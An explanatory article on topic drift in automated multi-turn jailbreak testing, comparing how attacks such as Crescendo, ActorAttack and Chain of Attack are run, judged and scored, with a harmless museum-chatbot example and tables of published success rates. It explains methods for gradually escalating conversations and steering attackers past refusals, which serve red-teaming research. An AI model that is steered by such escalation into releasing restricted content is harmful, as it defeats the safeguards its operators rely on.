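# Preventing topic drift in multi-turn adversarial prompting of language models

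## What topic drift is and how multi-turn attacks are tested

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests. Safety researchers test that training by attacking it, a practice called red teaming. An attack that gets a model to answer a request it should have refused is called a jailbreak. *Dialogue Action Tokens* (2024), a paper on planning in conversation, gives the usual reason for red teaming, which is that deliberately bringing out harmful behaviour lets developers find and reduce it before release.

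Many of these attacks are multi-turn, meaning they span a whole conversation rather than one message, and another language model often writes them. These automated attackers tend to cause topic drift, in which the model under test keeps answering without refusing, but its answers become less and less relevant to the attacker's goal. Topic drift wastes test runs and can distort the results. The model looks weaker than it is if testers count the off-topic answers as successful attacks, and stronger than it is if the attacker drifts off topic just before exposing a real weakness.

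### The parties to a test

Before each test conversation begins, the testers set a goal, which is the request that the attack should get answered. The attacker writes the adversarial turns, and the target model, which many papers call the victim, replies to them. A judge, usually a classifier or another language model, then decides whether a reply fulfils the goal.

Papers differ on which replies the judge scores. In *SoK*, a review of 45 multi-turn methods by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), the judge scores the output after every turn. The attack succeeds at the first turn whose score reaches a set threshold, and fails if the turns run out first. In *SEMA*, by Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), only the reply to the last turn counts. An attack that gets the answer it sought on turn three and then drifts off topic succeeds under the first rule but may fail under the second.

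As a harmless example, suppose a museum runs a quiz that asks visitors which bird appears on a Roman lamp. The museum has told its chatbot to keep the answer, a heron, secret, and an attacker tries to get the chatbot to reveal it. In one conversation, the attacker asks about the quiz, then the lamp, then the bird, and the chatbot names the heron. In another, the attacker starts with the same question about the quiz, but the chatbot replies that the lamp is in the Roman gallery, which also has some bronzes. The attacker asks about the bronzes, and by the fifth turn the two are discussing how Roman workshops cast metal. The chatbot has answered every question without revealing that the bird is a heron.

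Testers repeat this over many goals and report an attack success rate (ASR). ASR@k is the share of goals for which the judge accepts at least one of k attempts, so it can rise sharply with k. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, ASR@1 would be 30% and ASR@3 would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

### Why safety teams automate the conversation

Crescendo is a well-known multi-turn attack in which the conversation starts harmlessly and escalates gradually, building on the model's own replies. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2025) describe it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, and they also wrote a tool that runs it automatically.

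Single-turn tests miss many of the failures that multi-turn tests find. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a study by the security arm of the network company Cisco, automatically tested eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones. A later Cisco study used 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, far more than a team could reasonably write by hand. The tests also need to be repeated whenever a setting changes. In the later study, switching on the reasoning mode of one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, cut its multi-turn attack success rate from 88.30% to 43.47%, with the same prompts and test software.

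AI developers also automate the conversation. Anthropic describes its procedure in the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one underlying model with different safeguards. Policy experts specify who a synthetic user is, what the user wants and how the user goes about it. An older Claude model writes that user's turns, and graders apply a rubric for the risk area. In child safety tests without the additional safeguards or a system prompt (an operator's standing instructions), the model responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 84% of conversations. The two figures come from different test sets with different grading, so the extra turns may not account for the whole gap.

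In tests so far, extra turns alone have not helped attackers much. Li and colleagues compared a direct request, a request repeated with small changes, and a conversation about as long as the repeated requests that worked towards the goal. The success rates were 12%, 18% and 71% respectively against GPT-4o, and 5%, 9% and 44% against Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison covers one attack method and did not measure drift. Still, if long conversations help because their turns lead towards the goal, an attacker that drifts gains little from the extra turns.

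The same review sorts attack methods by how they pursue their goal over an interaction. Dialogue-escalation attacks shape the conversation so that the last request seems to follow from it. Strategy-refinement attacks keep the goal fixed and revise the plan for reaching it. Trajectory-branching attacks explore several related conversations and use the results of some to steer the others. Session-splitting attacks divide the goal among separate sessions and combine the results outside them. A method can belong to several of these groups. Drift is probably easiest to recognise when the whole goal is pursued in a single conversation, because there is only one course of discussion to compare against.

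### Three ways to leave the goal, and one way to rush it

Feng and colleagues define intent drift as a gradual shift away from the original harmful intent into "benign, irrelevant, or incoherent topics", a definition that covers three rather different failures.

In the Roman bronzes example, the conversation drifted into harmless talk. It remained pleasant and informative, and included nothing the museum would object to.

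A reply can also break a rule without achieving the goal. The chatbot might reveal the title of next month's exhibition, which it should also have kept secret, without revealing the heron. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a real case from a Crescendo run in *Analogy-based Multi-Turn Jailbreak against Large Language Models*. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, flagged the final reply as unsafe, although it was not the kind of text specified in the goal.

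Replies can also become incoherent. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Context Jailbreak Attack on Large Language Models From First Principles*, saw repetitive and chaotic output from the small model Vicuna, mostly in long texts. They attributed it to the model's limited abilities rather than to its safety training. A tester who counted such a failure as resistance would overestimate how well the model resists attacks.

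Whether any of this shows up in the results depends on the judge. Some judges merely look for refusal phrases and count everything else as a success; Feng and colleagues include one of these among the three in their main evaluation. A safety classifier asks whether the reply is harmful. A judge that holds the reply against the goal asks whether the attacker got what it was sent for. Here is how the three would score the museum conversations, if each did its own job perfectly:

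| Last reply of the chatbot | What happened | No refusal phrase? | Any rule broken? | Goal fulfilled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the heron | Stayed on topic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains bronze casting | Drift into harmless talk | Yes | No | No |
| Names the secret exhibition | Drift into a different breach | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeats broken phrases | Drift into incoherence | Yes | No | No |
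| Declines to answer | Refusal | No | No | No |

The exhibition row is open to dispute, because whether a harmful reply that strays from the goal is a finding or a false positive depends on what the test is for. A safety team may well want to know about that reply, and Anthropic's updated grading for its influence operations test counts partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful even when the model stops short of the full request. But the reply is not evidence that the model would have fulfilled the goal.

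The refusal in the last row often happens because the attacker asks too directly too soon, which is the opposite of drift. Demanding the quiz answer in the opening message is an example. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature exposure. The study compared successful and failed attacks of the same length, for example five turns, using a guard model to label each attacker turn as safe, controversial or unsafe. The failed attacks tended to be too aggressive early on or too mild towards the end. The paper calls the late mildness "harmfulness drift", which overlaps with topic drift but isn't the same thing. A mild question about the lamp and a mild question about bronze casting can both be labelled "safe", although only the first is on topic.

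How early an attacker can approach the goal depends on the target model. He and colleagues found that attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from an early refusal, while attacks on GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rarely did. So an attacker cannot do well just by staying as close to the goal as possible. Feng and colleagues similarly point out that a moderate detour can lower a model's defences, while a large one ruins the attack. Any rule for keeping an attacker on topic therefore has to allow some deviation, and nobody has a general answer to how much.

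### Why reading the replies makes it worse

Most multi-turn attackers are closed-loop: they read each reply before they write the next turn. In the notation of He and colleagues, the attacker draws its turn *x*ₜ from a probability distribution that depends on the goal *x*₀ and on everything so far:

*x*ₜ ~ π( · | *x*₀, *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here π is the attacker model and each *y* is a reply from the target. The attacker's input includes the goal at every turn, but the goal is one item in a list that grows by two items a turn, one of them written by the target.

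Suppose the target gives an evasive reply, as the museum chatbot did when it brought up the bronzes. A natural next question is about the bronzes, the reply adds more about them, and the attacker then has two exchanges about metalwork to build on. Feng and colleagues describe how small safe deflections near the start can lead later turns onto harmless tracks, and they think that attackers working from fixed strategy templates are especially prone to this. The deflection need not be clever, or even deliberate, because a language model that writes fluent continuations will tend to continue whatever is already in the conversation.

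An open-loop attacker writes all its turns in advance from the goal alone, so the target's replies cannot make those turns drift. However, it also cannot build on a promising reply or recover from a bad one. The target's answer may still be irrelevant to the goal, because the target can interpret an ambiguous last question in a harmless sense. The attacker's turns and the target's replies can drift separately, and measuring drift in one may miss drift in the other.

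### Older names, and a different problem with a similar one

In 2024, Sun and colleagues described "semantic divergence", in which an attack strays from its original target, and "pseudo-successful" jailbreaks, which a judge accepts even though the attack has strayed. They took attacks that had been counted as successes and measured how similar the attacking turns were to the goal and how well the output matched it, according to GPT-3.5-turbo. Many scored low on both, including attacks from existing methods such as Chain of Attack, which already used relevance to the goal to steer its turns. The ranking of methods deserves some caution because Sun and colleagues were proposing a competing method, which did better on their own measure. The ranking does not affect their more basic observation that a list of successes can include many off-topic conversations.

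Wu and colleagues used the term "semantic drift" in 2025, and Feng and colleagues used "intent drift" in 2026. "Drift" suits the closed-loop account better than "divergence" because it describes movement over the turns rather than the state of a finished attack. The papers otherwise describe much the same thing.

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) studies a different problem, context drift, which is a model's gradual departure from its own instructions or its user's goals over a long conversation. If the museum chatbot stopped following its instruction to keep the answer secret around turn eight, that would be context drift, and it would help the attacker, whereas topic drift hurts the attacker. Dongre and colleagues had models play customers in simulated shopping and airline conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the reference for staying on goal. They compared the models' word-by-word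 probabilities with GPT-4.1's using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ. The divergence levelled off, and reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the level at which it was estimated to settle fell from 20.4 to 17.6. The two problems may be related on the attacker's side, since an automated attacker is also a model that plays a user with a goal.

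### Putting a number on "on topic"

A program that keeps an attacker on topic needs to measure how close a text is to the goal. The usual measure uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

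The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the length of *a*. Let the museum goal have the vector (1, 0). A reply about the bird on the lamp has the vector (0.8, 0.6). Its length is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, so its similarity to the goal is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. A reply about bronze casting has the vector (0.6, 0.8), also of length 1, and scores 0.6. The angles are about 37 and 53 degrees. Because the formula divides by the lengths, only direction matters, and (1.6, 1.2) would score 0.8 as well.

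The number measures relatedness, not whether the reply reveals the answer, and no particular value marks the point at which a conversation has drifted. Researchers can calculate it for the attacker's turns, as Sun and colleagues did, or for the target's replies.

### Rewards for a conversation and rewards for a turn

An attacker can use similarity scores to choose the better of two candidate turns during an attack, and the scores can also be used to train the attacker. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and is updated so that high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. An outcome reward scores the result of the whole conversation, for instance 1 if the chatbot names the heron and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores a single turn.

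Several of the trained attackers use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which grades on a curve. The attacker makes a group of attempts at the same goal, and each attempt *i* gets an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if the attempt has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative advantage. Suppose the attacker tries the museum goal four times. One conversation gets the heron, and the others end in a refusal, Roman bronze and gibberish, so the outcome rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58.

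The refusal and the drift receive the same penalty, even though one attempt was too blunt and the other too vague, so they need opposite corrections. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing from the group. The basic multi-turn version of GRPO also gives every turn in a conversation the same advantage, so the sensible opening question about the quiz is penalized as much as the question about bronzes that made the attempt fail. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of a neighbouring field where models search for information over many steps, calls this setup simple and robust but slow to assign credit to the early steps that mattered.

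A process reward could distinguish between the turns if someone could define a good intermediate turn. A checker can often verify a step in mathematics or programming, but He and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no such check, because a turn's worth depends on its meaning and on the conversation around it. Halfway through the museum conversation, the heron is still secret whether the attack is going well or badly, so a judge that looks only for the answer returns 0 in both cases. Similarity to the goal at least differs between the two, at 0.8 for the lamp and 0.6 for the bronzes.

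## Replies that are neither refusals nor successes: eleven attackers against GPT-oss-20B

Besides measuring embedding similarity, one can look for drift by scoring the same replies with judges that use different standards. A reply that has drifted into harmless talk should pass a judge that only checks for refusals but fail one that compares the reply with the goal.

In *SEMA*, Feng and colleagues compared eleven attackers against one target model, GPT-oss-20B. Three of the attackers (FlipAttack, ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1) send a single message. The other eight use multiple turns: SEMA itself, Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorAttack, X-Teaming, GOAT, Foot-in-the-Door and Jigsaw Puzzle. The goals were all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and 159 from HarmBench, both public collections. Each attacker got one attempt per goal, and only the last reply counted.

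### What the three judges accept

The no-refusal judge checks for a fixed list of phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". The HarmBench classifier is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned for this job. Given the goal and the reply, it outputs yes or no. Its instructions exclude replies that are vague, very short or harmless, and replies that merely discuss the requested behaviour. The LLM classifier is GPT-4o-mini with similar instructions, plus a rule that a harmful reply does not count if it fails to satisfy the request. In the museum example, that rule excludes the chatbot's slip about the secret exhibition.

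These are the results on AdvBench, in percent of goals:

| Attacker | No refusal phrase | LLM classifier | HarmBench classifier | No refusal phrase, but failed the HarmBench classifier (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 88.3 | 6.5 | 19.2 | 69.1 |
| SEMA | 62.7 | 36.0 | 57.7 | 5.0 |
| Crescendo | 58.5 | 21.2 | 40.2 | 18.3 |
| X-Teaming | 45.6 | 15.0 | 30.2 | 15.4 |
| Chain of Attack | 42.1 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 35.7 |
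| GOAT | 36.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 30.6 |
| FlipAttack | 31.0 | 3.7 | 24.8 | 6.2 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 21.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 14.0 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 13.9 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 4.1 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle | 10.0 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| ADV-LLM | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The last column is the no-refusal rate minus the success rate measured by the HarmBench classifier. It gives the minimum share of replies that are neither refusals nor successes, because the classifier sometimes counts a reply containing a refusal phrase as a success, as it did for ADV-LLM. The list of refusal phrases includes "I do not", so a museum chatbot that named the heron and added "I do not know who made the lamp" would count as refusing.

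ActorAttack ranks first of the eleven attackers by the no-refusal judge, fourth by the LLM classifier and fifth by the HarmBench classifier. At least 69.1% of its conversations ended in a reply that was neither a recognisable refusal nor a success. Results on the HarmBench goals were similar. ActorAttack scored 91.7% by the no-refusal judge, 3.2% by the LLM classifier and 14.1% by the HarmBench classifier, and Chain of Attack scored 47.2%, 2.5% and 5.7% respectively.

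### Why the gap looks like drift, and what else could cause it

Feng and colleagues think ActorAttack's drop suggests strong intent drift. ActorAttack plans a conversation around people or things connected with the goal, and it may never return to the goal itself. In their example, the goal was a tutorial on identity theft, and the conversation ended with a question about a famous fraudster's influence on modern security practices. The museum equivalent would be an attacker that asks about the archaeologist who found the lamp and ends by asking how her methods changed excavation.

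One example does not show how common this is, but results on other target models are similar. Against Qwen2.5-3B, a small and fairly easy target, ActorAttack avoided refusal phrases for 99.2% of AdvBench goals but satisfied the HarmBench classifier for only 17.0%. SEMA scored 99.9% and 88.3% on the same model, so Qwen2.5-3B can evidently be made to produce the harmful answers, but ActorAttack mostly failed to elicit them. ActorAttack's results show a similar gap on Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to GPT-oss-20B.

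Still, the 69.1% probably includes several other kinds of failure. Many recent models give harmless information on the same subject instead of refusing outright. If the museum chatbot answers a direct question about the bird with a paragraph on how Roman artists depicted birds, the attacker has stayed on topic and the chatbot has avoided the question. A tester should count that as resistance by the target, not as topic drift by the attacker.

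The two classifiers also count vague answers as neither refusals nor successes. In their paper on StrongREJECT, another measure of attack success, Souly and colleagues (2024) called attacks that produce such useless answers "empty jailbreaks." Feng and colleagues also limited GPT-oss-20B to 1,000 tokens (word pieces) per completion, including the reasoning it writes before it answers, so a reply could be cut off before it contained either a refusal phrase or an answer.

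The classifiers can also disagree because of judge error. FlipAttack sends only one message, so there is no conversation in which to drift, yet it satisfied the HarmBench classifier for 24.8% of AdvBench goals and the LLM classifier for 3.7%, a difference of 21 points. The 12.7-point difference between the classifiers on ActorAttack therefore cannot be used to measure drift into other kinds of harm.

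On the other four target models, a fourth judge, the safety classifier Qwen3Guard, labeled 57.7% to 66.7% of ActorAttack's final replies on AdvBench unsafe, while the HarmBench classifier counted 14.7% to 20.2% as successes. Many replies may have been harmful without fulfilling the attack's goal. But Qwen3Guard judged each reply alongside the original harmful request, which may have made harmless replies look unsafe.

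### Rival attacks away from their usual target

Feng and colleagues ran all the rival attacks themselves, which is normal practice but gives them a stake in the comparison. They wrote their own implementations of Crescendo, Chain of Attack, GOAT and Foot-in-the-Door. For ActorAttack, they used the official code with its optional "dynamic modification" switched off. SEMA had also trained on 80% of the AdvBench goals. On the HarmBench goals, which it had not trained on, it no longer led Crescendo under the LLM classifier, and both scored 15.1%.

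The closed-loop attackers had a further handicap because they wrote their turns while talking to a different model, GPT-4.1-mini (or GPT-4o for X-Teaming). Feng and colleagues then replayed those turns to GPT-oss-20B. Suppose one museum chatbot mentions a bird and the attacker asks about "that bird". If the question is replayed to a second chatbot that has only talked about bronzes, it makes little sense, and the reply could look like drift even though the original conversation was on topic.

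Replaying does not seem to be the main cause of the gap for Chain of Attack. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the model used in its original conversations, the attack avoided refusal phrases for 88.8% of AdvBench goals but satisfied the HarmBench classifier for 14.8%. The reconstruction is harder to rule out as a cause, because Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported in *SEMA-Auto*, a follow-up to *SEMA*, that Chain of Attack's paper and released code disagreed and that they could not determine the exact mechanism.

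### Three figures for the same attack

Two other teams tested ActorAttack on GPT-oss-20B with HarmBench goals and reported far higher figures. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) used it as a baseline for their own attacker, DialTree, in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, and He and colleagues did the same for theirs, TRACE.

| Study | ActorAttack on GPT-oss-20B | ActorAttack on Llama-3.1-8B | Judge |
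|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (SEMA) | 14.1% | 9.6% | HarmBench classifier |
| Guo and colleagues (DialTree) | 32% | 12% | GPT-4o, top score on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| He and colleagues (TRACE) | 40.88% | 29.56% | HarmBench classifier |

The choice of judge cannot explain the largest difference, because the SEMA and TRACE studies used the same one. It may explain why the DialTree figure differs from the others. Guo and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of three human raters on 132 exchanges and found substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.747, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They also used 200 HarmBench goals rather than 159.

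Turn limits probably matter little here. Guo and colleagues allowed five turns by default, and ActorAttack averaged 5.0 turns in the *SEMA-Auto* tests, which ran it with the same default settings as in *SEMA*.

Which turns count matters more. In *SEMA* only the last reply counts, whereas He and colleagues count an attack as successful if any reply passes the threshold. Feng and colleagues scored ActorAttack both ways in *SEMA-Auto*, on five other target models with the HarmBench classifier. Its average success rate was 9.9% when only the last reply counted and 16.9% when any reply did, about 1.7 times as high. The same ratio would raise the 14.1% on GPT-oss-20B to about 24%. This is a crude estimate, but it suggests that the counting rule explains less than half of the gap between 14.1% and 40.88%.

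The length cap may also explain the gap. On Llama-3.1-8B, which does not write out its reasoning first, the SEMA and DialTree figures are close, at 9.6% and 12%. They diverge only on GPT-oss-20B, where reasoning uses up part of the 1,000 tokens. In *SEMA-Auto*, with a cap of 5,000 tokens, ActorAttack reached 22.4% on the larger GPT-oss-120B, again judged on the last reply by the HarmBench classifier. This result fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence because the model is different.

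Finally, all three studies report ASR@1, but "one attempt" can mean different things, since an attack may retry a turn or start again with a new plan within it. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps ActorBreaker, which comes from the same paper as ActorAttack. On GPT-4o, ActorBreaker succeeded for 64.8% of goals when it had up to 50 exchanges and could switch to another person or thing, compared with 30.8% when it had at most 10 exchanges and no restarts. A similar difference in how the teams ran ActorAttack could account for most of the remaining spread.

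*SEMA* and the TRACE study also give opposite answers about whether Crescendo or ActorAttack holds its goal better. On GPT-oss-20B, with the same classifier, Crescendo beats ActorAttack by 35.2% to 14.1% in *SEMA* but loses to it by 10.69% to 40.88% in the TRACE study.

### When the judge also decides where to stop

Many closed-loop attackers have an in-loop judge, which scores each reply during the attack and ends the conversation once it accepts one. If testers report that acceptance as the result, each scored reply adds another chance of a false success. Suppose the museum chatbot never reveals the heron, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of its replies. Scoring only the final reply would give a false success rate of 5%, while scoring up to ten replies and stopping at the first acceptance would give about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if the mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, since a judge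 that wrongly accepts one reply about bronzes may well wrongly accept the next, so the true rate could be lower.

Feng and colleagues tested how stable such acceptances are. They took conversations that an in-loop judge had stopped as successful and sent the same final reply to the same judge again, with the same settings. Crescendo's judge, GPT-4o, scores replies from 0 to 100 and accepts those that get at least 80. It accepted only 82.8% of the replies again on the second reading. X-Teaming's judge, also GPT-4o, repeated its top score 92.0% of the time. When Crescendo's judge changed its verdict, 71.0% of the new scores were 0, so most of these cases were not borderline. About one in eight of the replies it had first accepted got the lowest possible score on the second reading.

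The second score may be wrong, and Feng and colleagues re-scored only accepted replies, so their figures leave out successes that the judge missed. But an attack that stops at the first accepted reply tends to end on replies that scored high by chance, and some of those replies will have drifted.

A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same reply can still be wrong. TRACE and another trained attacker, TROJail, stop when the HarmBench classifier is more than 90% confident of success. The LLM classifier accepted only 61.6% of TRACE's declared successes and 51.6% of TROJail's. Some of the rejected replies may not be failures, given how much the two classifiers disagreed on FlipAttack.

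Counting only the last reply avoids giving an attack many chances, but it penalises attackers that don't detect success and stop. SEMA always carries out its whole plan. Of its conversations that succeeded at some turn, between 10.9% and 30.8% ended on a reply that the same judge rejected, depending on the goals and the judge. Feng and colleagues defend the rule because it puts single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same footing, and they report the any-turn figure separately. The any-turn figure may matter more to a safety team, because a later refusal doesn't undo revealing the heron.

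### Changing one part at a time

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to separate the strength of an attack from the conditions of its test. They ran Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker, Foot-in-the-Door and X-Teaming on the same 159 HarmBench goals. First they let each attack use its original judge and up to 50 exchanges. Then they required three judges to agree, and finally they also limited every attack to 10 exchanges, with no restarts and at most three retries per turn. On GPT-4o, the success rates were:

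| Attack | Own judge, up to 50 exchanges | All three judges, up to 50 exchanges | All three judges, up to 10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo went from fourth place to first. Requiring agreement can only lower a score, but it lowered Foot-in-the-Door's by 69 points and Crescendo's by only 9. Crescendo's small rise under the tighter limit suggests that differences of a few points are noise.

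Zhang and colleagues next replaced three components of Crescendo, one at a time, with their counterparts from the other attacks. Replacing the component that writes the turns made the most difference. Replacing the one that repairs failed turns, and then the one that decides whether to continue, retry or restart, had moderate effects. They kept the best version after each step, so they did not test every combination. A hybrid of Crescendo and X-Teaming then did better than either attack alone on 19 of 21 target models, although only one judge scored that test.

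The two strongest turn-writers, Crescendo's and X-Teaming's, read the target's replies before writing. Reading replies exposes an attacker to drift, as the bronzes example showed, but here the benefits seem to have outweighed that risk. *SEMA*, however, reports that an attacker that plans everything in advance beats both, though on replayed conversations. MT-JailBench cannot resolve this because it reports only success rates, which do not separate refusals from drift.

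### What a report has to state

Suppose an attacker got the heron from the museum chatbot in 20 of 100 test conversations. The chatbot resisted well if 75 of the others ended in refusals, but if those 75 drifted into talk about bronzes, it was hardly tested, and a better attacker might succeed much more often. Readers can detect drift only if the report gives the refusal rate alongside the success rate and lets them check the instructions given to the judges.

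The ActorAttack figures show that readers also need to know whether only the last reply or any reply counts, how many turns, retries and restarts one attempt includes, how long a reply can be, and whether the attacker wrote its turns for the model under test. If an in-loop judge ended the conversations, a different judge should score them afterwards.

Even with all of that, the cause of the gap would still be unknown. To find it, someone has to read a sample of the replies that were neither refusals nor successes and record whether the attacker drifted off topic, the target sidestepped the question, the answer was cut short or the judge was wrong. *SEMA* gives one such example for ActorAttack but no count, so we don't know how much of the 69.1% is drift.

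## Similarity to the goal as a search rule: Chain of Attack

*Chain of Attack* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) checks for drift during the conversation, when it can still be corrected, rather than after the conversation has finished. The attacker measures how similar each reply is to the goal and uses the result to decide whether to continue, rewrite its latest turn or go back. This was an early attempt to keep a multi-turn attacker on topic, and several later systems build on it.

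### The hypothesis behind the rule

Yang and colleagues assume that in a successful attack, the target's replies become more similar to the goal with every turn. The attacker first asks about harmless topics related to the goal, then moves closer to it in later questions.

The evidence from Yang and colleagues is thin. They designed 12 conversations by hand and measured the similarity of each reply to the goal with an embedding model called SimCSE. Similarity generally rose over the course of a conversation, but the conversations were meant to approach their goals step by step, so a rise was almost guaranteed. Yang and colleagues also did not compare them with failed conversations, which might have shown the same rise.

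Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TROJail*, later made that comparison with another attacker's conversations. Average similarity rose over the turns in successful attacks but not in failed ones. This supports the general trend but doesn't show that similarity rises at every turn of a conversation, because the average can climb steadily even if most conversations dip at some point.

### Three scores and four moves

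Before the attack starts, a language model drafts several complete conversations, and the system picks one as its starting point. It then sends the turns one at a time. For each candidate turn, it gets two replies from the target, one within the conversation so far and one to the same turn sent alone in a new conversation. This gives it three similarity scores to compare:

- *S*(*t*) is the similarity between the goal and the current reply, given with the earlier conversation as context.
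- *S*′(*t*) is the similarity between the goal and the reply to the same turn without that context.
- *S*(*t* − 1) is the similarity between the goal and the previous reply in the conversation.

The attacker chooses its move as follows:

- **Advance** if *S*(*t*) is higher than both other scores. The turn stays in the conversation.
- **Step back** if *S*(*t*) is lower than *S*(*t* − 1) but *S*′(*t*) is higher than *S*(*t* − 1). The attacker deletes the last turn it accepted and tries again from there.
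- **Regenerate** in every other case. The attacker writes a new version of the current turn.
- **Stop** when a judge finds that a reply fulfils the goal, or when the tries run out. Yang and colleagues allowed 20 tries and conversations of up to five turns.

The score without context helps the attacker work out what went wrong. If a question does well alone but badly in the conversation, the earlier exchange is probably the cause, so the attacker removes part of it. If the question does badly both ways, the question itself needs rewriting. A test program can easily delete a turn because it sends the whole conversation with each request.

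Here is how the rules would work on the museum quiz, with invented scores. The opening turn has no previous reply to beat, so we assume the attacker accepts it.

| Try | Turn | The attacker asks about | *S*(*t*) | *S*′(*t*) | *S*(*t* − 1) | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The quiz | 0.50 | 0.50 | none | Advance |
| 2 | 2 | The Roman gallery | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Advance |
| 3 | 3 | The lamp's decoration | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.62 | Step back |
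| 4 | 2 | The lamp | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.50 | Advance |
| 5 | 3 | How the lamp was made | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.72 | Regenerate |
| 6 | 3 | The bird on the lamp | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 | Stop |

On the second try, the chatbot mentions the gallery's bronzes. On the third, it answers the question about decoration as if it were about the bronzes too, and similarity falls. The same question scores 0.70 in a new conversation, so the attacker attributes the drop to the gallery turn and deletes it. On the fifth try, the chatbot explains metal casting. The question scores poorly with or without context, so the attacker rewrites it. The next reply names the heron, and the judge ends the attack.

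In the original experiments, the judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered yes or no. The judge is separate from the similarity scores, so the similarity rule cannot discard a reply the judge has accepted, but it can discard a turn that would have led to an accepted reply.

### The original results

Yang and colleagues tested two versions of their attacker. The first sent the drafted conversation unchanged. The second, which they called CoA-Feedback, used the similarity rule and also revised its turns after reading the replies. They compared both with PAIR, an earlier attacker that repeatedly rewrites a single message in response to feedback. These are the success rates on the 50 goals that PAIR's developers had selected from AdvBench:

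| Target model | Draft sent unchanged | CoA-Feedback | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 42% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 28% | 10% |
| ChatGLM2 6B | 32% | 94% | 86% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 34% | 90% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 68% | 60% |

All five models are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They also don't show how much the similarity rule contributed, because CoA-Feedback differs from the unchanged draft in at least three ways: it follows the rule, reads the replies before writing, and can retry a failed turn. Any of these could raise the success rate. Retrying also gives the judge more chances to wrongly count a reply as a success.

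PAIR's results suggest that reading the replies and retrying matter a great deal. PAIR has no similarity rule and no multi-turn conversation, but it came within 10 points of CoA-Feedback on every model except Llama 2, and beat it on Vicuna. To isolate the effect of the similarity rule, Yang and colleagues would have needed to test a third version of CoA that read the replies and had the same number of tries but didn't use similarity.

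Yang and colleagues also tested the 50 AdvBench goals that OpenAI's moderation tool rated most toxic. CoA-Feedback beat PAIR on all five models, by 60% to 44% on Vicuna and 32% to 6% on Llama 2. This is better evidence for the whole system. However, they note that their method tended to turn into a single-turn attack on more aggressive goals, so its advantage on this set may have had little to do with guiding a conversation.

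### Much lower success in later tests

Other teams have since used Chain of Attack as a baseline for their own attackers and reported very different results. The highest figures in the table below, apart from those in MT-JailBench (Zhang and colleagues), come from *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Goals | Target models | Success rate | How the study counted success |
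|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Three collections | Four | 5.8% on average | HarmBench classifier, best of three attempts |
| Feng and colleagues | AdvBench | Three | 11.7% on average | LLM classifier, last reply of one attempt |
| Feng and colleagues | HarmBench | Three | 16.4% on average | HarmBench classifier, last reply of one attempt |
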